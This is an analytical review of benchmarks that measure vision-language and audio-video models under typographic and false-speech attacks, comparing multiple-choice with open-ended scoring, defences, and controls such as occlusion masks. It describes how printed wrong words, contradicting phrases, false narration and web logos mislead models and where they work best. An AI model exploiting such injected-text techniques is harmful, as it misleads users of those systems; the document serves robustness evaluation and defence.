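Accuracy depended heavily on the scoring method. On the cropped ImageNet pictures, the same replies from one version of BLIP-2 scored 0.9% by exact match, 35.5% when they only had to contain the class name, and 57.1% by CLIP-Match. LLaVA, a chat model that writes long sentences, scored 0% by exact match and 45.1% by CLIP-Match.

CLIP-Match always assigns a class, even when the reply does not determine one. Suppose a picture shows a dog and the model says "animal". If the classes are dog, cat, horse and so on, CLIP-Match picks the class whose name is closest to "animal", so a true reply may be marked wrong. Always accepting broader terms would not work either, since a model could then say "object" every time and be marked correct. The tester needs a rule for answers that are right but too general.

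Ging and colleagues use a follow-up question for replies that are too general, such as "dog" for a Newfoundland. When CLIP-Match marks a reply wrong, the program searches the broader categories above the correct label in a hierarchy of terms for the one most similar to the reply. If the similarity is at least 0.37, a threshold the researchers chose by looking at examples, the program uses that category in the question, as in "What type of dog is this?" Otherwise, it asks about the type of "object", so that the question does not reveal anything the model has not already said. It then scores the new reply in the same way.

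Asking a follow-up question about the type of object raised accuracy on ImageNet by about a third on average, relative to the first answers. The BLIP-2 version that had scored 57.1% rose to 67.2%, close to the 69.2% that BLIP-2 achieved by matching the same pictures against the list of class names. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from answering freely therefore came from uncertainty about how specific the answer should be. The comparison does not isolate the effect of format, though, because matching against a list does not involve generating text, and the follow-up gives the model a second attempt. The follow-up can also fail to produce a more specific name. For example, one model that had called a slip-on shoe a "shoe" replied "black" when asked what type of shoe it was.

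Ging and colleagues did not test attacked images. Their rule would need care in an attack study because an attack that makes more replies wrong would also trigger more follow-up questions, and the final score might then miss some of the attack's effect.

### What the options give away

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of how specific an answer should be, because all the options can be equally specific. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025), which tests whether models can place pictures in a taxonomy, therefore uses questions with four options from the same taxonomic level. It acknowledges that this is easier than choosing from the whole taxonomy and uses easily confused labels to compensate.

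Multiple choice is easier partly because the list contains the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. The model can also reach the answer by elimination. *DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) gives some idea of how much elimination helps. The benchmark covers counting, the order of objects, common sense, culture, and details that earlier models had described wrongly. In the standard version, exactly one of four options is right. In another, any number may be right, from none to all four, so ruling out three options no longer proves that the fourth is right.

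On questions about the order of objects that still had exactly one right option, the accuracy of Google's Gemini Flash fell from 71.6% in the standard version to 50.0% in the new one, and GPT-4's fell from 52.8% to 33.3%. Human accuracy fell only from 96% to 87%. Guessing is harder in the new version because there are 16 possible combinations instead of four choices. But if Gemini Flash either knew an answer or guessed blindly, as the guessing correction assumes, harder guessing alone would have lowered its score only to about 64.5%. Most of the remaining drop probably occurred because the model could no longer answer by elimination and had trouble judging options one at a time.

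Some lists of answer options let a model answer without the question. In the traffic-sign example from RIO-Bench, anyone who sees the street scene and the four options can guess what the question asks. This is harmless in a test of object recognition, but it undermines a benchmark meant to measure reasoning about a question.

In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) left out the question and gave models only the image or video and the options. Across five models and six benchmarks, average accuracy was 51.6% without the question and 61.1% with it. They also used CLIP alone to pick the option that best matched the picture, and it was right 42.1% of the time. Often, only the right option describes something visible.

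The paper reports that this "easy option bias" affects more than 80% of questions. The bias is real but not nearly as widespread as that figure suggests, because a question counts as affected if at least one of five models gets it right without seeing the question. If the five models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − (4/5)⁵ = 67% of questions with five options and 76% of those with four. A stricter count, which includes only questions that all five models get right, gives 27% for NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, and 14% for MMStar, a set about images. By chance, all five models would pick the right one of five options only (1/5)⁵ = 0.03% of the time. (The paper puts this at 3.2%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

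The proposed repair, GroundAttack, replaces the wrong options but keeps the picture, the question and the right answer. One model describes the picture, and a language model uses that description to write 128 wrong answers. GroundAttack then sorts these into four groups by meaning and keeps the one from each group that best matches the picture. The table shows how this changed Qwen2.5VL-7B's accuracy. With the new options, random guessing would score 20%.

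| Benchmark and options | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, original | 79.6% | 62.3% |
| NExT-QA, GroundAttack | 50.4% | 25.6% |
| MMStar, original | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| MMStar, GroundAttack | 51.8% | 33.1% |

On NExT-QA, the clean error rate when the model was given the question rose from about 20% to 50%, although the videos, questions and right answers were the same. The baselines of two multiple-choice tests can therefore differ as much as those of a multiple-choice test and an open-ended one. The repair worked less well on MMStar, where the model still did clearly better than chance without the question.

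Some of the added difficulty may come from faulty questions. Zhang, Li and Fernando inspected options by hand but ran no human study of them, so an option written to match the picture could also be correct. Even among the questions that AutoConverter's checker rated highest, people judged 5% to be faulty, about half of them because the original dataset had the wrong answer. When the researchers removed AutoConverter's step for repairing ambiguous options, average accuracy on one benchmark fell from 40.7% to 37.8%, but the quality ratings also fell, which suggests that the questions were harder partly because they were worse.

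A model that picks the option most similar to the picture could be especially easy to mislead with a pasted word, because the word might make the picture more similar to a wrong option that matches it. This is a plausible explanation for some typographic attacks, but Zhang, Li and Fernando tested no altered pictures, so their results provide no evidence for it.

### When the list or the instructions change

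The other variations in *DARE* keep the standard format of four options with exactly one right answer, but vary other details. In the variation that affected accuracy most consistently, each question comes with three different lists of options, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly with all three. On the counting questions, LLaVA 1.6 scored 45.2% with one list and 11.6% on this stricter measure. The researchers read its choice from the probabilities it gave each letter. The right number stayed the same across the lists, but its wording changed, for example from "3" to "there are 3", and so did the wrong options. The largest drop in any category was 34.2 points, for Gemini Flash on questions about culture, but the stricter test in that category used only 178 of the original 223 questions.

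LLaVA could score as low as 11.6% across all three lists even if the lists were about equally hard. A model that is right 45.2% of the time on each list, independently, will be right on all three about 9% of the time, while a model that answers the same 45.2% of questions correctly on every list will still score 45.2%. LLaVA's result is much closer to independence, so its success with one list did little to predict its success with another. By contrast, Idefics2, another open model, lost only 1.7 points on the culture questions under the same scoring method. An attack study therefore has to use the same list for the clean and attacked versions of a question. Otherwise different options could alter the answer, and the tester would wrongly attribute this to the image.

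Sterz and colleagues also tested three wordings of the instructions that gave the same information. The standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings ranged from 0 to about 20 points, depending on the model, category and reply format.

The format of the reply mattered even more for some models. Idefics2 answered 59.1% of the ordering questions correctly when it could reply with a letter and none when it had to reply in JSON. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to its training, which taught it to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. An attack study that required JSON would record a raw ASR of 100% for this model, but its conditional ASR would be undefined because it would have no correct clean answers to flip. Gemini Flash did slightly better in JSON on the ordering questions, so no single reply format is fairest to every model.

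Some language models also favour a certain position in the list of options. Sterz and colleagues cite studies of text questions that disagree about the cause. Two found that the position of the right answer matters, while another attributed the preference to the letters or numbers that label the options.

Zhang, Su and colleagues shuffled the answer options in their benchmark twice and retested six models, and no model's average score moved by more than 0.5 points from its original value. They conclude that multiple-choice evaluation is robust to option order. That is fair for average scores, but individual answers may still have changed.

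Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks C on the other 40. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, it gets 10 of those 40 right and scores 70%. After the options are shuffled, on average 7.5 of the 10 lucky guesses become wrong and 7.5 of the other 30 become right, so the score stays at 70%. If a tester shuffled the options separately for the clean and attacked images, an attack that did nothing would have a conditional ASR of 7.5/70, or 10.7%. Using the same order for both images removes this error, but the 10 lucky guesses still count as questions the model knew unless the tester also reruns the clean images with the options shuffled.

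## The same attacked images under both question formats

A tester can measure how much the question format changes an attack's effect by showing a model the same attacked picture twice, once with answer options and once without. RIO-Bench, the benchmark behind the traffic-sign example, does this with six vision-language models. Four of the models have a larger drop in published scores without options, while LLaVA-1.5-13B and SmolVLM-2B have a larger drop with them. The result for those two models is more reliable, because the open-ended scoring rule tends to exaggerate an attack's effect.

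### How RIO-Bench pairs the questions

Waseda and colleagues started from TextVQA, a set of questions about the writing in photographs. The photographs come from Open Images, which also labels the objects in each picture, so the researchers could write questions about objects for the same scenes. They kept one TextVQA question per photograph and had 21,953 photographs for training and 3,166 for testing.

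Open Images often gives a photograph several labels, and one label may include another, as "animal" includes "cat". The researchers dropped the broader label in such cases, favoured specific labels among the rest, and used CLIP to pick the one that best matched the picture. That label is the right answer to the multiple-choice question. The open-ended question accepts any label that remained after they dropped the broader ones.

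The three wrong options are at different distances from the true object in the Open Images class hierarchy. The "hard" option normally has the same parent class as the true object, the "medium" option has the same grandparent, and the "easy" option shares only a more distant ancestor. For the traffic sign, the hard, medium and easy options were a fire hydrant, a house and a boy.

The attack word is always one of the three wrong options. The researchers printed it at a random place on the photograph where it did not cover existing writing. Each photograph has three attacked versions, one for each distance, and the models answer questions about all three in both formats.

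In the multiple-choice questions, the attack word is therefore always one of the listed answers. RIO-Bench has no multiple-choice questions that leave it out, so if a model does worse on multiple-choice than on open-ended questions, the benchmark cannot show whether the cause is having options at all or having the attack word among them.

The order of the options also differs between the clean and attacked versions in most of the paper's printed examples. Shuffling the options separately for each version would inflate a conditional ASR calculated from the same data but should hardly affect average accuracy.

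### The published scores

The table gives the six models' scores before any defence. The attacked scores are averages over the three distances, and the percentages in brackets are relative drops.

| Model | Options, clean | Options, attacked | Drop | Open-ended, clean | Open-ended, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 19.8 (21%) | 56.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 (37%) |
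| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 24.2 (26%) | 56.5 | 42.3 | 14.2 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 31.0 (32%) | 59.6 | 26.0 | 33.6 (56%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 23.7 (25%) | 58.7 | 29.4 | 29.3 (50%) |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 36.3 (38%) | 57.6 | 13.0 | 44.6 (77%) |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 40.8 (44%) | 53.7 | 31.9 | 21.8 (41%) |

One printed word in the image lowers every model's score by at least 14 points in both formats, but the models' ranking by size of drop depends heavily on the format. SmolVLM-2B has the largest drop on multiple-choice questions but only the fourth largest on open-ended ones.

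For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two drops differ by only 0.9 points. With 3,166 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy near 50% is also about 0.9 points, so this difference could easily be chance. The gaps for the two Qwen models and Llama are larger. However, relative drops are not comparable between the two formats, because the open-ended scores are not accuracies. For Llama, the relative drop is 77% on open-ended questions and 38% on multiple-choice questions.

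### A redirected answer can lose two points

An open-ended reply gains a point if it matches an accepted object and loses one if it matches the attack word. The object or attack word counts as a match if it is among the five Open Images classes that CLIP-Match finds closest to the reply. Each reply therefore scores 1, 0 or −1, while a multiple-choice answer scores 1 or 0.

The next table shows how much the score falls when an attack changes a reply about the traffic sign. For simplicity, we assume that the five closest classes include only the objects that the reply names.

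| Clean reply | Attacked reply | Loss with options | Loss when asked freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | House | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic sign | Fire hydrant | 1 | 2 |
| Traffic sign | Traffic sign, fire hydrant | Not on the list | 1 |
| House | Fire hydrant | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters because the models earn far fewer points on clean images without options. An attack cannot reduce multiple-choice accuracy on a question the model already got wrong, but under the open-ended rule it can still take a point away by changing one wrong answer into another.

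To compare the formats fairly, we would need to know how often the attack made the models lose the right answer. Let h₀ and h be the shares of clean and attacked replies that match an accepted object, and let m₀ and m be the shares that match the attack word. The published open-ended drop is then

(h₀ − h) + (m − m₀).

Only the first part, h₀ − h, is comparable with a drop in multiple-choice accuracy. Waseda and colleagues publish only the total of the two parts. A printed word is very unlikely to make a model name that word less often, so m − m₀ should be zero or more, which means h₀ − h can be no larger than the published drop.

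This is enough to show that two models lost less accuracy on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy fell by at most 14.2 points without options, compared with 24.2 with them, and SmolVLM-2B's fell by at most 21.8, compared with 40.8. Their relative drops were also smaller without options, though only by about 1 and 4 percentage points, respectively, if the whole open-ended loss came from losing correct answers.

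For the other four models, the open-ended drop remains larger than the multiple-choice drop only if lost right answers make up more than 96% of it for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 92% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 81% for both Qwen3-VL and Llama. If the models replaced the right object with the attack word every time, that share would be 50%. Qwen2.5-VL would then lose 16.8 points on open-ended questions and 31.0 on multiple-choice questions, and all six models would lose fewer points on open-ended questions.

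The true share could even be below 50%, since the question "What objects can be seen in the image?" invites a list. A model that adds "fire hydrant" to an otherwise correct list loses a point even though it still gives the right answer. Multiple-choice accuracy has no equivalent penalty, so the two drops are not directly comparable.

The comparison is less clear for relative drops. If every lost point came from such replacements, Qwen3-VL and Llama would have relative drops of roughly 25% and 39% without options, almost the same as with options. The other four models would have smaller relative drops without options than with them.

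### Correct answers can lose a point too

The scoring rule's second problem comes from checking five classes instead of one. Suppose the picture shows a bottle, the attack word is "mug", and the model correctly answers "bottle". If "mug" is among the five class names closest to "bottle", the reply scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though the model never mentioned a mug. This should happen most often with hard attack words, which belong to classes close to the right answer.

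We can check this with the models that Waseda and colleagues trained to resist these attacks. One of their training methods uses only attacked object questions and makes the models almost immune on the multiple-choice test. After this training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.7% with medium attack words and 99.7% with hard ones, but its open-ended score fell from 58.1 to 44.0. The table shows the same pattern for the other models. Its first two columns of figures are for the original models.

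| Model | Fall from medium to hard, with options | Fall, open-ended | Fall, open-ended, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.2 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.0 | 17.7 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 7.7 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 8.2 | 14.2 | 12.9 |

Open-ended scores fall by about 14 points almost regardless of the model or its training, most likely because of the scoring rule. Waseda and colleagues conclude that attack words closer in meaning to the true object mislead models more. The multiple-choice results support this, but much of the apparent support from the open-ended results probably comes from correct replies that lost a point.

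Some of the fall in the original models' scores is probably still real. A model that repeats the attack word loses the point at every distance, so the scoring problem should take fewer points from it when the word gets harder. Llama seems to repeat the word often, given its low scores, but it still lost 13.3 points.

The clean baseline score probably doesn't include this penalty. The appendix applies the same metric to all open-ended object questions, but a clean image has no attack word, and the paper doesn't specify which word, if any, the program subtracts. After the object training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 61.3 on clean images. If the program had subtracted the hard word there too, the score should have been close to 44.0, so the published drop at the hard level is partly due to the change in scoring rules.

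The easy attack words largely avoid this problem. Five of the six trained models scored only about 2 points lower on easy attacks than on clean images, and SmolVLM-2B scored 4.9 points lower. The original models' drops on easy attacks were as follows.

| Model | Drop with options, easy words | Drop without options, easy words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.6 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.3 | 7.3 |
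| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.4 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 32.1 | 38.4 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 36.1 | 14.8 |

With easy words, the open-ended drop is larger for only two models instead of four, and for Qwen3-VL the difference is negligible. These are still the published scores, in which a redirected answer can lose two points. Llama is the best candidate for a model that is more vulnerable without options, but at least 84% of its open-ended drop would have to come from lost right answers. (In relative terms, the published open-ended drops are still larger for the same four models as before, because their clean scores are so much lower.)

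The scores are not good evidence that typographic attacks generally work better on open-ended questions. For LLaVA-1.5-13B and SmolVLM-2B, the attacks clearly lower the score by fewer points on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. For the other four models, we can't tell which format the attacks work better on until someone publishes the two parts of the score separately.

### Open-ended questions about the writing itself

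RIO-Bench also attacks the original TextVQA questions, such as "what kind of beer is this?", which are open-ended as well. The drops are much smaller on these questions. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 84.6% to 78.1%, and the drops across the six models ranged from 4.4 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 9.3 for Llama.

On these questions, the model has to read one piece of text and ignore another. The language model Llama-3 wrote an attack phrase that was a plausible answer to the question but contradicted the right one, such as "Go" for a sign that reads "Stop". The researchers then located the text the model needed to read and placed the attack phrase some distance away. They excluded the nearest positions because even people might have found the result ambiguous.

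That distance may account for part of the difference. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B with a false word placed at different points in two pictures, and found that the word worked best close to what the question was about. In RIO-Bench, likewise, all six models scored lower when the attack phrase was at a middle distance than when it was far away.

The text questions also use a different scorer, VQA accuracy, which gives no points for repeating the attack phrase but doesn't subtract any. This difference can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-VL drops 6.5 points on the text questions, and doubling that as a rough allowance for a subtraction gives 13 points, still well below its 33.6-point drop on the object questions.

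The questions are also narrower. "What objects can be seen in the image?" has many acceptable answers, and a model that lists everything it detects may include the printed word. A question about a particular brand or number specifies which piece of writing to look for, but this does not always help. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers added the word "Dell" to a picture of a monitor with "iMac" written on it, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Dell" when asked for the monitor's name.

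On open-ended questions, the same model's score can therefore drop by 6.5 points or 33.6 points, depending on the task, the attack and the scorer. Comparing only the multiple-choice object questions with the open-ended text questions would have wrongly suggested that removing the answer options makes models several times more robust.

### How defences fare in each format

Waseda and colleagues tested three defences. One is a two-step prompt that Cheng and colleagues had proposed. It tells the model to describe the picture without using any text in it, then to answer the question from that description. The two steps roughly double the time needed for an answer.

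The other defences train the model further on 16,000 examples. Object-only training, which the paper calls ignore-text training, uses attacked object questions, half of them with options and half without. Mixed training replaces half of those with attacked text questions, so the model is also trained to read. The table gives the average score on attacked object questions after each defence.

| Model | Options: prompt | Options: object-only | Options: mixed | Open-ended: prompt | Open-ended: object-only | Open-ended: mixed |
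|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.4 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 43.9 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.7 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 44.6 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 37.7 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 31.8 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 73.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 33.0 | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 57.6 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 40.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 |

The prompt raised the open-ended scores of all six models but the multiple-choice scores of only four. The multiple-choice score fell from 73.7% to 71.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 72.4% to 64.0% for Qwen3-VL. An evaluator who tested Qwen3-VL in only one format could call the prompt slightly helpful (open-ended) or harmful (multiple-choice).

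The two multiple-choice failures have different causes. The prompt also reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's clean accuracy from 93.5% to 86.1%, so its drop under attack shrank from 19.8 to 14.7 points. Qwen3-VL's clean accuracy hardly changed, and its drop under attack grew from 23.7 to 32.2 points.

The open-ended gains need the same caution as the drops. A prompt that stops a model from repeating the attack word can add two points to the score for one corrected answer. Llama's rise from 13.0 to 33.0 may therefore reflect a much smaller increase in correct answers.

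(The paper's main table also contains what looks like a copying error. For five models, the percentage changes next to the clean open-ended scores repeat those from the multiple-choice column. For example, the table marks LLaVA-1.5-7B's score with the prompt as an 8% fall, although it rose from 56.0 to 57.8.)

Training probably defends models about as well on open-ended questions as on multiple-choice ones, at least against attacks like those used in training. It seems to work almost perfectly with options and only partly without them, but most of the remaining open-ended gap occurs with hard attack words, where even correct replies probably lose points. With easy words, Qwen2.5-VL scored 59.2 after object-only training, close to its clean score of 61.3.

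The near-perfect multiple-choice scores may be misleading. In every attacked multiple-choice question used for training, the word in the picture was one of the wrong options. A model could learn to rule out whichever option appears in the picture, and the attack would then help it answer correctly.

The scores fit this explanation fairly well. After object-only training, all six models were more accurate on pictures with hard attack words than on clean pictures. Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.4% on clean pictures, 98.5% with easy words, 98.7% with medium words and 99.7% with hard ones. A model that ignored the printed word should do equally well in all four conditions, whereas one that rules out the printed option should gain most from a hard word, because that removes the option it was most likely to confuse with the right answer.

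Results on another dataset, Typo-D, are mixed. Its questions have two options, so ruling out a printed wrong option leaves only the right one. After object-only training, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 93.4% on clean pictures and 97.9% on attacked ones, and Llama's accuracy also rose under attack. But LLaVA-1.5-13B dropped from 78.6% on clean pictures to 61.0% on attacked ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored below chance on both. A direct test would be to print the name of the right object, or a word missing from the options, and check whether the trained models still answer correctly.

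Waseda and colleagues also applied mixed training to one part of a model at a time. When they trained only the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, its multiple-choice accuracy on attacked images was 62.3%, slightly lower than the original 65.9%. When they trained only the language model, accuracy rose to 98.5%. They take this to mean that the language model learns when to rely on text. The language model would probably also be the part that learns to rule out an option, because that requires comparing the word in the image with the options in the question.

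Object-only training did the most harm on the text questions. Accuracy on clean text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 72.3% to 35.4% for SmolVLM-2B. In the monitor example, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "computer monitor" after this training, where it had previously read the name "Dell". Mixed training avoided most of this loss. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 53.2% on clean text questions, and Llama improved from 65.5% to 81.3%.

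### Studies that come close to the same comparison

No other published study seems to test a model on the same attacked images both with and without answer options, although the literature on these attacks is large and one may exist. Several studies hold part of the design constant.

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares videos with misleading text, accurate text and no added text, but all its questions have four options. *CDH-Bench* (2026) asks both a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question about each picture, but models never answer in free text. Its 300 pairs each have one picture that agrees with common sense and one that contradicts it, for instance in the number of rows of teeth in a mouth, and no picture contains a planted answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) moves from fixed-choice questions to other formulations because models may exploit the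 answer format without using the picture. Its altered images test whether models use visual evidence at all, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker.

Practical limits can also determine the question format. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) gave InstructBLIP only two options, the true label and the attack word, because the model handled longer lists badly. According to the paper, measuring untargeted success would have required all 1,000 ImageNet labels as possible answers.

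Chen and Ghadiyaram's audio and video experiments seem to show that attacks succeed much less often under the open format. When they put false text on the screen, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer to 56.7% of questions on WorldSense, which lists a few options, but to only 2.6% of the visual questions on MMA-Bench, which have 49 possible labels. Correcting for how often the model gave those answers without the attack (9.5% and 0.15%) narrows the gap only slightly, to 52.2% against 2.5%.

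The two datasets use different videos, however, and WorldSense is much harder for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which answered 69% of the clean questions on WorldSense correctly, compared with 97% of the visual questions on MMA-Bench. A model that is unsure of an answer may be easier to redirect in any format.

In the speech attacks, the wording of the false message also differed between the datasets. On WorldSense the voice said "the answer is" and read out a wrong option, while on MMA-Bench it only named an object. Such differences can have a large effect. In a further test on WorldSense, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 23.2% of the time when the voice named only the option's letter and 64.0% when it read out the option's content. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 33.5% and 35.6%.

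## Experiments that separate the attack from ordinary error

When a model gives the attacker's answer on an attacked image, the attack may not be the reason. The model might have given that answer on the clean image too. The added text might have covered something the model needed to see, or any added text might have had the same effect. A few studies include control conditions that test these explanations.

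### How often the clean answer was already the target

Chen and Ghadiyaram report how often models gave the target with and without the attack. Their WorldSense results can be used to check the earlier formula, which divides the clean error rate by the number of wrong options to get the clean target rate. Chen and Ghadiyaram pick each target from three wrong options, so WorldSense questions have four options in total. *WorldSense* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also describes 25% accuracy as comparable to random guessing, which is consistent with four options.

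The attack in this table is false speech added to the soundtrack. The last column corrects the attacked rate for the observed clean rate, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean error | Predicted clean target rate | Observed clean target rate | Attacked target rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 51.3 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 60.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 44.3 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 61.4 | 54.9 |
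| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.7 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 56.3 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 40.3 | 13.4 | 14.6 | 48.3 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.7 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 43.4 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 32.2 | 24.6 |
| ChatBridge | 66.4 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| PandaGPT | 70.5 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 0.6 |

The prediction is within two points of the observed rate for six of the eight models. ChatBridge is the clearest exception, with a gap of about five points. With 1,585 questions, chance would typically move the observed rate by only about one point. One possible cause is the string-matching rule, which might count a reply that quotes several options as choosing more than one of them.

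Correcting for ordinary error matters most for the weakest models. Under attack, PandaGPT gave the attacker's answer to about a quarter of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 32.2%. PandaGPT gave that answer almost as often without the attack, whereas the attack more than tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate.

Raw rates can even rank two sets of questions in the wrong order. Music-AVQA, a dataset about musical performances, has separate questions about the picture, the sound, and both. The table shows Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's results on each type, again with false speech as the attack.

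| Question about | Clean error | Clean target rate | Attacked target rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 33.1 | 4.3 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| Sound | 19.0 | 18.8 | 18.6 | −0.3 |
| Both | 43.0 | 22.2 | 38.6 | 21.1 |

The attack did not increase the target rate on questions about sound, although the attacked rate alone makes the model look more vulnerable on them than on questions about the picture. Without the attack, nearly every error on the sound questions already matched the target (18.8 of 19.0 points), which happens when a question has only one plausible wrong answer, such as "no" instead of "yes".

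The attack still lowered accuracy on the sound questions by 2.1 points, but the additional wrong answers weren't the ones the speech had named.

A defence can have the reverse effect, reducing the target rate by more than it raises accuracy. Chen and Ghadiyaram trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the same 998 videos, one with the original sound and the other with false speech added. The copy trained on the original sound gave the target answer to 924 of the 1,585 attacked WorldSense questions. The copy trained with false speech answered 107 of those 924 differently, but only 59 of its new answers were right. Overall, the target rate fell by 6.3 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.7.

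The remaining wrong options can also act as a control within each question. Chen and Ghadiyaram measured how much the attack raised the score that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gives the target's answer letter as it processes a question, then subtracted the average change for the two other wrong options. If the speech merely confused the model, the result should be positive about half the time. In one of the model's late layers, it was positive for 105 of 113 questions. It was also positive for 27 of the 28 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the attack, so the speech pushed the model towards the target even on questions that don't count towards the attack success rate.

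### Why attacks work better on WorldSense than on MMA-Bench

On-screen text led Gemini 3.7 Flash to give the target answer far more often on WorldSense (56.7%) than on MMA-Bench's visual questions (2.6%). Correcting for how often the model gives that answer without the attack hardly narrows the gap. The length of the answer list is only one possible cause.

*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) introduced MMA-Bench, in which the class labels follow the question and the model chooses the one that best describes the video or the sound. The questions are therefore not really open-ended. The comparison is between a short list of answers and a long one, and it provides no evidence about free-form replies.

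The benchmarks also select their material in opposite ways. Hong and colleagues wanted hard questions that require both sound and picture, and their videos average 141 seconds. They sent questions back for revision if all of their test models answered them correctly. Chen, Chakka and colleagues wanted clear examples, and most of their clips last about ten seconds. They kept a clip only if Qwen2.5-Omni-7B confirmed that the object was visible and audible, first from each stream alone and then with both present. Two people then checked the clips that passed, and 658 of 1,102 remained.

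This selection also shows how much the question format can change a model's clean accuracy. For every clip in the benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had answered "yes" to a question such as "Is the cat clearly visible in this video?" But when it had to pick the label from the full list, it got only 76.7% of the visual questions right.

Even with the same clips and labels, an attack's success rate can depend on whether the question is about the sound or the visuals. In MMA-Bench, on-screen text redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash to the target on 12.2% of sound questions, nearly five times the rate for visual questions, although the model's clean accuracy was similar (95% for sound and 97% for visual questions). The number of options was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

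The gap between the benchmarks also varies by model. With on-screen text, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the target answer on 50.3% of MMA-Bench's visual questions and 73.2% of WorldSense questions. Correcting for clean target rates leaves the first figure unchanged and lowers the second to 67.5%. The ratio between them is then about 1.3, compared with about 21 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a longer list does protect models, it protects some far more than others.

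The targets may also differ in plausibility between WorldSense and MMA-Bench, in addition to the difference in the speech attack's wording described earlier. A wrong option on WorldSense was written for its question, while a random label on MMA-Bench could be "horse" for a video of a church bell.

To isolate the effect of the list, a tester could ask about the same MMA-Bench clips once with four labels and once with all 49, keeping the target and the added text the same. The tester would still need to measure the clean target rate under both conditions. PandaGPT got 71% of the visual questions wrong but never gave the target on a clean clip, although the formula gives a rate of 1.5%. The formula assumes that every wrong reply is one of the listed labels, but a weak model may often say something else.

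### Covering the same part of the image

The clean target rate does not control for evidence that pasted text or a logo hides, because the clean image still shows everything. The occlusion control in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* works as follows:

1. Paste the misleading item onto the image and record the model's answer.
2. Go back to the original image, cover the same area with a plain mask, and ask again.
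3. Discard the image if the model gets the masked version wrong.
4. Count how often the model gives the attacker's answer on the attacked versions of the remaining images.

Suppose a logo makes a model give the target answer on 50 of 100 photographs. A plain mask in the same place makes the model misclassify 20 of the photographs, 15 of which are among the 50. Excluding those 20 leaves 35 successes out of 80, so the attack success rate is 44% instead of 50%. The control also accounts for the clean target rate, since a model that classifies the masked image correctly is not giving the target answer without the logo.

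The researchers used this measure for attacks with logos and with words that don't exactly match the target class. They collected about 87,000 such items from a large set of captioned web images and tested which ones pushed models towards a particular class. The misspelling "senors", for example, made models more likely to classify a person as a senior. The researchers kept the most effective items, chose the best position for each, and measured success on images they had not used in the search.

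Some attacks succeeded about 90% of the time, and certain combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%. Text worked best, followed by graphics that contained text and then graphics without any. The attacks covered part of each image, but that alone cannot explain their success, because the models still classified the same images correctly when only that area was covered. These rates are for the strongest items the researchers could find, so an arbitrary logo would probably have much less effect.

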